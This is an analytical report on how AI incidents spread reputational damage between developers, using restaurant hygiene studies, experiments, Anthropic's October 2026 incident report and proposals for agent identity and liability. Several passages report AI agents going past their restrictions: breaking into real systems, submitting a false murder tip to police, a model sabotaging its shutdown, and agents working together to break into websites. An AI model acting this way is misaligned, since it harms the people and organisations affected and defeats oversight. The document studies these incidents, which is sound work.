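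Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, studied 127,111 inspections of 24,304 restaurants in Los Angeles County between July 1995 and December 1998. Inspectors gave each restaurant a score out of 100 but had almost no power to punish a low one, and customers rarely saw the results. After a television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens in November 1997, the county began in January 1998 to give every inspected restaurant a grade card to display in its window.

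The cards gave each outlet its own record. If franchisees had been free-riding on the chain's name, their outlets should have been dirtier than company-owned ones before the cards and should have caught up afterwards.

| Average hygiene score | Company-owned, before cards | Franchised, before cards | Company-owned, after cards | Franchised, after cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chains | 82.9 | 81.8 | 92.7 | 92.9 |
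| Burger King | 87.0 | 82.1 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| El Pollo Loco | 82.7 | 77.8 | 93.2 | 92.2 |
| KFC | 81.5 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| Jack in the Box | 83.6 | 82.1 | 94.8 | 93.2 |
| Taco Bell | 85.4 | 85.4 | 95.3 | 95.6 |
| McDonald's | 81.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 | 92.7 |

Across all chains, the gap of about one point disappeared. The pattern is strong at Burger King, El Pollo Loco and KFC, absent at Taco Bell and slightly reversed at McDonald's. At Jack in the Box, the gap remained after the cards were introduced. Scores also bunched near the top once customers could see them, which would shrink any gap. But the spread among chain outlets only roughly halved, so bunching alone would have left a gap of about half a point.

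Some of the evidence is less clear. Jin and Leslie had to infer who owned an outlet from whether the owner's name looked like a person's or a company's. When they compared each restaurant with itself over time, the cards raised scores at franchised outlets by 1.1 points more than at company-owned ones. In another comparison, adjusted for city and each restaurant's later scores, the gap before the cards were introduced was only 0.16 points and could have been chance.

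Results are also mixed for outlets that changed hands before the cards were introduced. The average score at 34 outlets that went from a franchisee to the chain rose from 79.6 to 80.9, as free-riding would predict. But the average at 20 outlets that went from the chain to a franchisee also rose, from 78.9 to 83.2, where free-riding would predict a fall. Jin and Leslie suggest that any new owner may begin by making improvements.

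Even if the one-point gap was entirely due to free-riding, it was small compared with the benefit of belonging to a chain. Before the cards, franchised outlets scored five points above the average for all restaurants, though part of that lead could come from better equipment or training. To isolate the effect of reputation, Jin and Leslie compared how much scores rose once the cards made reputation less important. They rose by about four points more at independent restaurants than at chains. Apparently, chain restaurants had already been keeping their kitchens cleaner because they shared a name, and this was true even of most free-riders.

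This result fits the models in which a large group does well if someone monitors its members, though it seems to contradict the theory that free-riding cancels the benefit of a shared name in a large group. Chains carry out their own hygiene inspections, and outlets were cleaner in chains with a larger share of their American restaurants in Los Angeles, perhaps because those chains could supervise them more easily.

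An operator who builds an agent on a well-known model is like a restaurant franchisee, and two methods used with restaurants could make the operator more careful. The developer can inspect operators' work, as a chain inspects its kitchens, or someone can publish a reliable record for each operator. Los Angeles could introduce its hygiene grade cards cheaply because trained inspectors were already visiting every restaurant, but registries such as ERC-8004 publish ratings without inspections.

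### Judging all AIs by one

Some foreign buyers could not tell one Chinese dairy from another. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) asked whether people have the same difficulty with AI. In two online experiments, American participants read a story about an office assistant, described to some as a human and to others as an AI, who does calculations, looks up information and writes summaries. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment to create an excuse for falling behind. This disrupts the whole department before a deadline, and many colleagues get into trouble. In the other version, the assistant follows the rules and downloads ordinary software for the job.

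Participants then rated the assistant and its group on scales from 1 to 7. They answered six questions about how likely each was to do wrong, for example by breaking the law against an authority's orders, and six about how likely each was to do good, such as saving someone at the risk of getting hurt. A third set of questions covered how much moral concern each deserved.

The first experiment had 720 participants. The assistant had no name, and its group was either chatbot assistants or human personal assistants. The second experiment had 684 participants. The assistant was called Ezal, which people in a pilot study had placed midway between human-sounding and machine-sounding, and its group was either AIs in general or humans in general.

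| Group rated on how likely it is to do wrong | After the harmless act | After the harmful act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants (first experiment) | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants (first experiment) | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general (second experiment) | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general (second experiment) | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, one assistant's misconduct damaged the whole group's reputation, whether the group was human or AI, and the difference in damage between the two could have been due to chance. In the second, the misconduct damaged the reputation of AIs but had no detectable effect on that of humans.

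Partial eta squared measures the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. By this measure, the assistant's conduct explained 13% of the variation in the first experiment and 6% in the second. The difference between the AI and human versions explained a further 4% in the second experiment. Participants also became less willing to believe that the group would do good or deserved concern, but these effects were smaller. The average ratings for these two measures do not always fit the paper's significance tests, so the ratings of wrongdoing are more reliable.

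Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard in which people judge AIs more harshly. That describes how the ratings changed, but not where they ended up. AIs in general started with a better reputation than humans in general and lost part of it because of one AI. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants still thought AIs less likely to do wrong than humans.

The experiments can't show why a named AI still damaged its group while a named human did not. The second experiment differed from the first in three ways: the assistant had a name, the group was much broader, and participants rated both humans and AIs. Manoli and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people see humans as varied and AIs as much alike. They also suspect that people have too little experience of AI to hold settled views about it.

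The second explanation is that people have less experience with AIs than with humans, which would not require prejudice. Suppose someone's opinion of AIs is based on the equivalent of nine cases and their opinion of humans on 999. One more case makes up a tenth of the evidence about AIs but only a thousandth of the evidence about humans, so the same misdeed should change their opinion of AIs much more. If this is the reason, spillover should shrink as people become familiar with different AI systems. Only about a fifth of the participants in the second experiment said they used AI or robots at work.

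Both experiments used one fictional office. They also excluded the roughly 18% of recruits who could not correctly say whether the assistant was a human or an AI, so the remaining participants were probably more attentive than the general public.

Other experiments found a similar effect for ordinary mistakes. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, with more than 3,000 participants, on errors in government welfare programmes. An AI's failure lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than an official's failure lowered their opinion of other officials. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports the same result in four further experiments in different settings. It attributes the difference to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors.

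That belief is partly correct, because a flaw in a model's weights stays until the developer replaces the version. This is a better reason to distrust other copies of the same model than to distrust another company's model. But Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes, so a customer who sees one company's chatbot get a fact wrong may have some reason to doubt another company's.

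Misconduct seems to vary more. In Arena's test of dangerous requests, the worst model complied twelve times as often as the best. Someone who judged all 15 models by the worst one would be badly wrong about several.

### Which name do people blame?

Participants in Manoli and colleagues' experiments read about "a chatbot" or "a smart artificial assistant", with no developer or model named. The ratings therefore show that blame can spread to AI as a whole, but not how much of it would fall on a named brand instead. If the story had named the model, participants might have blamed that model and thought no worse of the others, just as better-informed countries were more forgiving of clean dairies.

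Researchers could test this directly by telling all participants about the same misdeed by an AI agent and then asking them to choose a second agent. Some participants would learn that the second agent had the same developer as the first, some that it ran on the same model version, and some that it had nothing in common with the first except being an AI. Comparing their choices would show whether people attach a bad reputation to the developer, the model version or AI in general. Varying the operator's name as well would show whether people still trust a careful operator when its model has a bad reputation.

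The same test would work with AI agents as the customers, since agents increasingly choose products and hire other agents for their users. Spillover could be more abrupt with these customers. Human buyers read different news and react at different times, but thousands of agents running on the same model and given the same report might all drop a brand at once. They might also all ignore the report. The AI customers in Erlei and Meub's simulated market largely ignored dishonesty, although that experiment concerned individual sellers rather than brands.

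### From opinions to purchases

The dairy and car studies measured sales, while Manoli and colleagues measured opinions immediately after a fictional story. Their participants did not have to choose, pay for or give up a product, and the researchers did not check whether the opinions lasted.

A fall in trust affects a purchase only if it changes which option looks best. Suppose a customer values one AI agent at 10, a competing agent at 8 and a human contractor at 5, all after subtracting the price. If a scandal lowers the value of both agents by 2, the customer still chooses the first one. If it lowers both by 6, they are worth 4 and 2, and the customer hires the contractor. Distrust of all AI can therefore grow for some time without affecting sales and then suddenly have a large effect. Because it lowers both agents equally, it doesn't change which of them the customer prefers, just as Arena's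 voters became harsher without changing which models won.

The size of the effect would also depend on the job. A customer with no practical alternative may keep using an agent they no longer trust, while someone with a sensitive task can give it to a person instead.

### What shared blame does to a careful developer

Spillover can weaken a developer's incentive to be careful even when everyone knows who is at fault. Suppose a scandal costs the developer responsible 80% of its business and every other developer 50%. If no competitor has a scandal, a developer that avoids its own saves 80% of its business. If a competitor does have one, the careful developer loses 50% anyway, so its care saves only 30%.

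If a developer has five competitors, each with a 10% chance of a scandal, the chance that at least one of them has a scandal is 41%. Avoiding a scandal of its own then saves the developer about 60% of its business on average. With twenty such competitors, the chance rises to 88% and the average saving falls to about 36%. Each developer gains more from being careful when the others are careful too, so an industry can slip into carelessness much as Tirole's groups slip into corruption.

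Careful developers also have a reason to want their competitors supervised. In this example, a developer with five competitors loses an average of about 20% of its business to their scandals, however well it behaves. It cannot remove a careless competitor the way a firm can fire a worker or a chain can drop a franchisee, so it would need outside rules or inspections. Better public information would also help, because developers have more to gain from avoiding scandals when a scandal does less harm to those who didn't cause it.

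The argument so far depends on the responsible developer receiving most of the blame. In the second experiment by Manoli and colleagues, the harmful act added 2.79 points to the rating of how likely Ezal was to do wrong, and 1.10 points to the same rating for AIs in general. People distinguished the individual from the group, but the individual they blamed most was one assistant, and a short-lived instance has no future business to lose.

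People may also blame the company less when they blame the AI more. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo gave 180 participants stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. They also rated from 1 to 7 how much the AI seemed to have a mind, for example by making plans or feeling emotions. Each additional point on that scale went with 3.8 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and about 3 percentage points less for the company.

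Since the shares had to add up to 100%, more blame for the AI meant less for someone else. The results are also correlational, and people who readily see minds in machines may differ in other ways. But the reduction was mainly in the company's share, and Joo found no significant reduction for the programmers or the government. In a follow-up experiment, giving the AI a name, an age, hobbies and a dog made people see more of a mind in it. If that also moves blame away from the company, a developer could weaken its own incentive to be careful by giving its agent a personality.

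## The developer's brand: Anthropic's report of October 2026

Rival developers share blame because customers confuse them. Blame also spreads among a developer's own products, because the developer gave them one name. Anthropic, for example, sells models ranging from the small Haiku to the far more powerful Mythos under the name Claude, a practice economists call umbrella branding.

### One name as a bond

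Birger Wernerfelt's *Umbrella Branding as a Signal of New Product Quality* (1988) compares putting an established name on a new product to posting a bond. The firm risks its existing sales, because customers who are disappointed with either product may stop buying both. This risk is greater for a firm that knows the new product is bad, so customers can treat the shared name as a sign of quality. Luís Cabral's *Stretching Firm and Brand Reputation* (2000) similarly concludes that, among firms with the same past record, only those of high enough quality extend their name to a new product.

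The bond can also make a firm take more care. This works if the firm would lose more in future profit from everything sold under the name than it would gain by skimping on all its products at once.

Suppose a developer sells five models that each earn 1 per period. At the discount factor of 0.95 used earlier, each model's future profit is worth 19. By skipping safety tests, the developer could save 30 on one model and 5 on each of the others. If every model had its own name, the developer would skip the tests on the first, because 30 is more than 19. If all five shared a name, skipping the tests on any one would put the future profit of all five, 95, at risk. Even skipping every test would save only 50, so the developer does them all.

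The shared name adds nothing when the temptation is equally strong for every model. If skipping tests saved 30 on every model, the developer would gain 150 and lose 95. Reducing the staff who monitor all its agents could be such a temptation, because one decision saves money on every product.

A very good reputation can also let a developer keep its customers after a single failure. Suppose customers think a careful developer has a public failure in 5% of years and a careless one in 50%, and suppose they leave once they are less than 75% sure the developer is careful. One failure then divides the odds that it is careful by ten. If customers were 90% sure, their confidence falls to 47% and they leave. If they were 99% sure, it falls only to 91% and they stay, although a second failure would lower it to about 50%.

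How much a failure damages trust also depends on what customers expected. If they believed that a careful developer had a public failure only once in a thousand years, a single failure would reduce their confidence that the developer is careful from 99% to 17%. A company known for its concern with safety, as Anthropic is, may therefore lose more trust after a failure than its good reputation would lead people to expect.

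### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes cases in which Claude overstepped on real websites during tests and the company's own use. The report sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and getting around limits on Claude's own tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, partly because they had asked it not to.

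The press paid most attention to a false tip about a murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18 the model reached a site where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". It left the name and contact fields empty. The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

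The police learned of it from Anthropic on October 7, 81 days later. Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew. According to a White House statement quoted by Prokerala, the company discovered the incidents in late September. If the tip was one of those incidents, Anthropic took nine to eleven weeks to find it and another one or two to tell the police.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) had reported more serious cases on July 30, in which models including Mythos 5 gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents by reviewing about 141,000 transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that this review missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material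 for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. The batch contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published its own findings on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

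*Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one of Anthropic's responses, a program that detects when a model aggressively probes a test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gains internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also paused some training and reassigned teams, which had to meet security conditions before returning to their usual work. In October Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

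### Which name took the blame

Most of the headlines blamed Anthropic. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) is typical, and Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) also leaves out the model's name. Fortune's headline added "Claude". Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (2026) refers to the company's agents in general. Сизов's Ukrainian report (2026) is titled *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* ("Anthropic cannot reliably control its AI agents"). The instance that sent the tip had no name, and none of these headlines mentions the model, Haiku 4.5, though Fortune and Prokerala identify it further down.

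The police also treated the company as responsible. In a statement, they called on technology companies to prevent their systems from submitting false information. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*, reports that police officials met Anthropic's representatives.

At PocketOS, several firms had supplied parts of the agent, and each could blame another. Here Anthropic trained Haiku 4.5, wrote the task and ran the agent, so it was both developer and operator. Blame for the tip fell on Anthropic, the only party that could have prevented it.

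Responsibility was more divided in the security tests. A misunderstanding involving a testing partner left Anthropic's test environment online. The UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, which was its standard practice at the time but has since changed, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general releases. An outsider who reads only that Claude broke into a real system would blame Anthropic for all of it.

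The developer's name is a better guide to future behaviour here than the model version. The incidents involved Haiku 4.5, Mythos 5, an early Opus 4.6 and an internal research model, which differ in age and ability. Anthropic says that in most of the October cases Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Сизов reports that the company considers its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, still insufficient for searching the web and using computers. A weakness in how Anthropic trains models for these tasks could affect any Claude model that performs them.

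The incidents are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. In September Anthropic judged the behaviour in the four break-ins unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But there is only limited support for the possible excuse that the model thought everything was simulated. When researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm and still attacked. The false tip also needs a different explanation, because nobody had asked Haiku 4.5 to attack anything.

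### Was OpenAI any different?

OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Сизов writes that OpenAI's agents had worked together to break into websites, including some run by the Australian government, in search of information. By contrast, Anthropic said that each of the four break-ins by its agents involved a single instance, which did not coordinate with other agents or try to hide what it had done.

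Counting reports is a poor way to compare the two companies. One report may cover a single event or months of activity, and the totals depend on where people looked. Anthropic's first review found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, while the UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 21% of its 43 runs. A customer would need to know how many comparable tasks each company's agents had carried out and how thoroughly the company had checked them.

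The information is also less useful to customers because the two companies' conduct is similar. A bad mark against Anthropic may be accurate but give them no reason to switch to OpenAI.

### From October to December

The White House described the October incidents as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", much harsher language than Anthropic's own. In mid-October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). That investigation had begun in the summer, so the October report cannot have caused it. Later that month, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The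 FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly starting that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the law doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

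Anthropic faced more public criticism on November 18, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called it "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to the organisers' newsletter. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers also cite its decision in February to drop unilateral commitments to pause. These are complaints about company strategy, so the statement is weak evidence that the false tip or the other October cases damaged the brand.

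No published sales figures show whether Anthropic lost customers over the incidents. Even a rise in revenue after October would not prove that the incidents did not hurt sales, because the company released a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2, on November 9, and business customers may have signed contracts that they cannot leave at once. The theory of the brand as a bond is about lost future sales, and that evidence is missing here. The visible consequences so far have come mainly from governments and critics.

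### The reward for silence

Anthropic says it published the October report because it believes in being transparent about what its models do. A developer that cared only about profit would compare the cost of publishing an incident with the risk of being found out. If publishing would cost it 10 in lost business and exposure after a cover-up would cost 30, it would lose less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure was below one in three.

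The chance of exposure may be far lower for small incidents. The Philadelphia police had not noticed the false tip, and Axios reported in July that two of the organisations whose systems Claude had entered had not noticed either. If the chance of exposure is 5%, a developer that stays silent loses only 1.5 on average, which is 8.5 less than it loses by disclosing. Silence would no longer be the better choice if the loss from exposure were at least 200.

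A more valuable brand gives the developer more reason to prevent incidents, but also more reason to hide them. If the brand is worth five times as much and every loss grows in proportion, both incentives grow fivefold, and hiding an incident saves 42.5 instead of 8.5. Being able to stay silent also weakens the incentive to prevent incidents. In the original example, precautions that cut the chance of an incident from 20% to 10% save an average of 1 for a developer that publishes incidents, but only 0.15 for one that stays silent.

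Outside investigators affect what becomes public. Anthropic could not have kept the UK institute's findings secret, because the institute held the evidence and published first. METR did not find the fourth break-in, but its investigation helped bring it to light, because Anthropic came across the missing transcripts while gathering material to share.

Economic theory also suggests why silence might not protect a developer even if nobody investigates. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) considers a seller who can withhold information but cannot lie about it. If customers know that every seller has information, the sellers with the best news publish it. Customers then think worse of those who stay silent, so the sellers with the next-best news publish too, and so on until only those with the worst news have nothing to gain by publishing. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary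 Information* (1985) shows that this can break down when customers are unsure whether a seller has any news, and a developer that never searches its transcripts can truthfully say that it knows of no incidents.

The developer that searches hardest can therefore look worst, as in this invented example.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 20 | 60 |
| Share found by its own monitoring | 90% | 10% |
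| Incidents published | 18 | 6 |

Both developers publish everything they find. A customer who counted the reports would choose B, which has three times as many incidents as A.

Customers could correct for this if they knew what share of incidents each developer's monitoring catches. An outside auditor could estimate that share by planting harmless imitation incidents and counting how many the monitoring caught. If A's monitoring caught nine in ten and B's caught one in ten, dividing each published total by the matching share would recover the true figures of 20 and 60. Real incidents may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the estimates would probably be too low.

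### A duty to report

A law can require developers to report incidents, at least those they have found. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2025, gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

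These duties concern severe harm, such as death, injury or the disruption of critical infrastructure. A false tip that a police website treated as spam is far less serious. But minor incidents can reveal a fault before it causes a disaster, and an agent that ignores a restriction on a harmless form might also ignore one on a dangerous form.

California's deadline also runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. If Anthropic found the false tip in the last week of September, it told the police within 15 days of finding it, though 81 days had passed since the tip. A reporting deadline alone gives a developer no reason to look for incidents sooner and some reason not to look at all. The law would also have to set a standard for monitoring, and somebody would have to check that developers meet it. Outside auditors might do this. Six large developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI,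 have agreed to hire them by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

American pilots can send confidential accounts of mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. A similar system for AI would encourage developers to report near misses and let them learn from each other's. But anonymous reports can't help customers choose between developers, so a careless developer loses no business over them. It would make sense to keep near misses confidential but publish serious incidents under the developer's name.

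### What would show that lost reputation changed conduct

Anthropic's changes since August fit the idea that a valuable brand makes a developer careful, but fear of regulators or a wish to repair a fault could also explain them. Axios noted in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing or slowing some of their work but neither was stopping.

Evidence that the brand plays a part would have to start with a measured loss. Cancelled contracts and lost bids in the weeks after each disclosure would be the most direct measure, especially if customers also dropped Claude products unrelated to the incident, as Wernerfelt's argument predicts. If Anthropic goes public, changes in its share price on the days of such reports would be another measure, although the price would also reflect expected fines.

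Then someone would have to link the loss to a decision. Internal budgets and messages might show whether managers paid for better monitoring because customers were leaving or because a regulator had contacted them. The FTC's questioning of executives could reveal some of this. Without such records, one could compare developers. If reputation matters, those that lost more business should afterwards spend more on prevention than those that lost less, even when both face the same regulators.

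The company can also improve its own conduct without improving that of its models. Switching off internet access stops a model from reaching real websites during a test, but doesn't change its tendency to work around restrictions. To see whether that tendency has changed in later versions, an outside tester could repeat the UK institute's exercise on them, with the outside world safely simulated. The tester would need more than 43 runs, because a new model that behaved well in all 43 could still have a true rate of unsanctioned actions as high as 7%, a third of the rate that the institute observed. A model that recognised the simulation might also behave better in it than on the real internet.

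## Tying each agent to someone who pays: identifiers, owners and insurance

A developer that loses customers after an incident has a reason to improve, but the people its agents harmed get nothing. Legal liability can make someone compensate them, and the prospect of paying encourages care even if no customer ever hears of the incident. But a victim needs someone to sue, and the volunteer whom the matplotlib agent attacked could not easily have sued anyone because the agent's operator never gave a name.

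### Which human, and which AI

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. *Thin identity* links an AI's act to the human or company that may have to answer for it, much as banks must link an account to its owner. *Thick identity* establishes which AI actor did it. An actor here is any group of programs that pursues one coherent set of goals.

They want thick identity because they doubt that pressure on humans will be enough. When a Walmart employee attacks someone, the law may hold the company liable for hiring or supervising the employee badly. It also punishes the employee, who knew the plan and could have dropped it without losing anything. An AI agent likewise makes many decisions that no human reviews. They argue that if the agent pursues a goal, a penalty that gets in the way of that goal will change what it does.

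The penalty has to reach the right actor. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and everyone blames Anna for whatever either of them does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter her. If both twins are happy as long as one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's offences and transfer her own money to Betty before a court can take it, so the law has to treat the twins as one.

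Copies of an AI could resemble either pair. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care what happens to their copies. If so, the right way to count actors could differ between models.

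### A company run by AIs

Their proposal avoids having to count AIs. An *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation, would be a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its owners would have to disclose who they are, and a change of ownership would take effect only once someone recorded it publicly. As in an ordinary company, owners could normally lose only what they had invested.

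When someone creates an A-corp, an AI manager receives a private key, a secret code that lets it sign for the company. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs. One copy might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A bank or seller would check each signature and the token's limits against a public registry. After an accident, investigators could trace the token back to the company and its owners. The company could not argue that a rogue copy had exceeded its authority, because the law would treat every signed act as the company's own.

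This takes care of thin identity. For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on what they call the resource constraint thesis:

1. Whatever an AI agent's goal is, it needs money and computing power to pursue it.
2. An A-corp holds these resources under a registered name, so a court can take them away.
3. The AI with the key therefore shares broad powers only with AIs that have the same goals, and gives the rest narrow tokens.
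4. Managers that misjudge this lose the company's money. Without money the company cannot pay for computing, and it dies.
5. The A-corps that survive behave like single actors with stable goals, and they take precautions to avoid paying damages.

Outsiders don't need to know how many AIs are in the company or what they want. But the third step assumes an AI can tell what it wants and what other AIs want. Arbel and colleagues accept that managers will often get this wrong, so they need the fourth step.

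An A-corp's record would be more useful for collecting damages than for predicting conduct. Its software could change while its name stayed the same, as with an ERC-8004 account, but the company would still owe its debts.

### Too little to lose

Liability is also slow. A lawsuit may take years, while an agent started for one task may reach its goal within the hour, so taking the company's money later would not thwart that goal. The threat of a lawsuit still deters the human owner, and an AI manager with long-term plans, if such managers exist.

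A company with few assets has little to fear from a large claim, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose an A-corp could cause $1 million of harm, and a precaution costing $5,000 a year would cut the annual chance of that from 3% to 1%. The precaution would prevent an average of $20,000 of harm a year, four times its cost. But an A-corp with only $100,000 can lose no more than that, so the precaution would save it an average of just $2,000 a year. It would need at least $250,000 in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

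Competition would then favour careless A-corps. An A-corp that skips the precaution ends up with $3,000 a year more on average than one that takes it, so it can grow faster.

Owners could also split their assets on purpose. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this split alone did not make him personally liable. An operator could similarly put each agent in its own A-corp.

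Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage this. They also note that courts can make owners pay when they underfund a company, mix its money with their own or use it to hide fraud, and they want courts to do so more readily for A-corps. Customers might refuse to deal with an A-corp that could not pay damages, but strangers harmed by its agent have no such choice, so a legal minimum of capital or insurance would protect them more reliably.

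### Acts that nobody signs

The signature shows that someone used a valid key or token, but not that the act was wise or that the owner wanted it. A thief with the master key could spend the company's money and commit it to contracts. Arbel and colleagues intend this risk to make managers guard their keys. Narrow tokens would limit the damage. But PocketOS mistakenly believed its token was narrow, so someone still has to set the limits correctly and make them easy to understand.

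A bigger gap is that many harmful acts need no signature. A seller wants to know who is paying, but anyone with the default password can get into a badly secured server. The false murder tip went through a web form that accepted blank contact details. The agents in the imaginary break-in at the defence contractor used default credentials, so the intrusion itself might leave no signature to trace.

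Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that take significant public actions to register and businesses to check their credentials, with penalties for failing to do either. They give four reasons why voluntary use will not be enough: accidents involving strangers, agents that lie about who they are, customers who prefer secrecy, and businesses that would rather not check. Even a legal duty would not make attackers identify their agents during a break-in. Investigators might still trace the attack through the company that sold the computing power, if it had verified its customer's identity and kept records.

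### Answers to critics

One of the three objections Arbel and colleagues address is that they treat software as human. They reply that liability requires only goal-directed behaviour, not feelings. This is fair in principle, but it leaves open how well today's agents respond to penalties. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, lost sales changed the agents' conduct very little until a note prompted them to reconsider.

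The second objection is that an AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do serious harm. They answer that A-corps would keep those resources visible and open to seizure, and that lawful profits would make breaking the law less attractive. This helps if the harm builds up gradually, but a court can't deter an AI that can achieve its goal in a single act before anyone can respond.

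The third is that successful A-corps could gradually take economic power away from people. They answer that governments could tax A-corps and limit their size, and that people would still have the vote.

The article also says it will address catastrophic one-off harms and criminals who switch identities, a tactic known as whitewashing, but its section on objections covers neither. Public ownership records would help against whitewashing only if officials checked that the named owner was the real one.

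Argentina may test a weaker version. On May 29, 2026, its government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), welcome the rule that such a company must pay for harm its agents cause. But the bill doesn't provide for digital keys, a dedicated registry or disclosure of owners, so a victim may not be able to find out which company to sue. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to financial and political systems. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think registration and credentials that officials can revoke would address his concern.

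### What existing identifiers record

Several identification schemes need no new kind of company. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers modelled on aircraft tail numbers. Each instance, roughly one chat session, would get a unique identifier with information attached, such as test results, past incidents or the name of the company running it. An agent that started other agents could give them a link to its own identifier, so that investigators could trace a whole influence campaign to one source.

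The incidents could involve one instance, one user, one version of a system or all its versions, so a single identifier could lead to several records. Chan and colleagues expect an instance's history to matter mainly for long-running agents. They recommend limited trials, for example with agents that make payments, and would still let agents without identifiers use services.

An identifier is useful only if outsiders can trust it. Someone could alter it in transit, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Digital signatures can prevent much of this, but they don't stop an identifier's author from putting false information in it.

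The Agent Name Service is closer to practical use. It began with *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), a proposal for a directory of agents, and is now a Linux Foundation project whose specifications are still drafts. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), an agent's name combines a web domain with a version number. A registration authority checks who controls the domain, issues a certificate for the version and records the event in a log that nobody can secretly rewrite.

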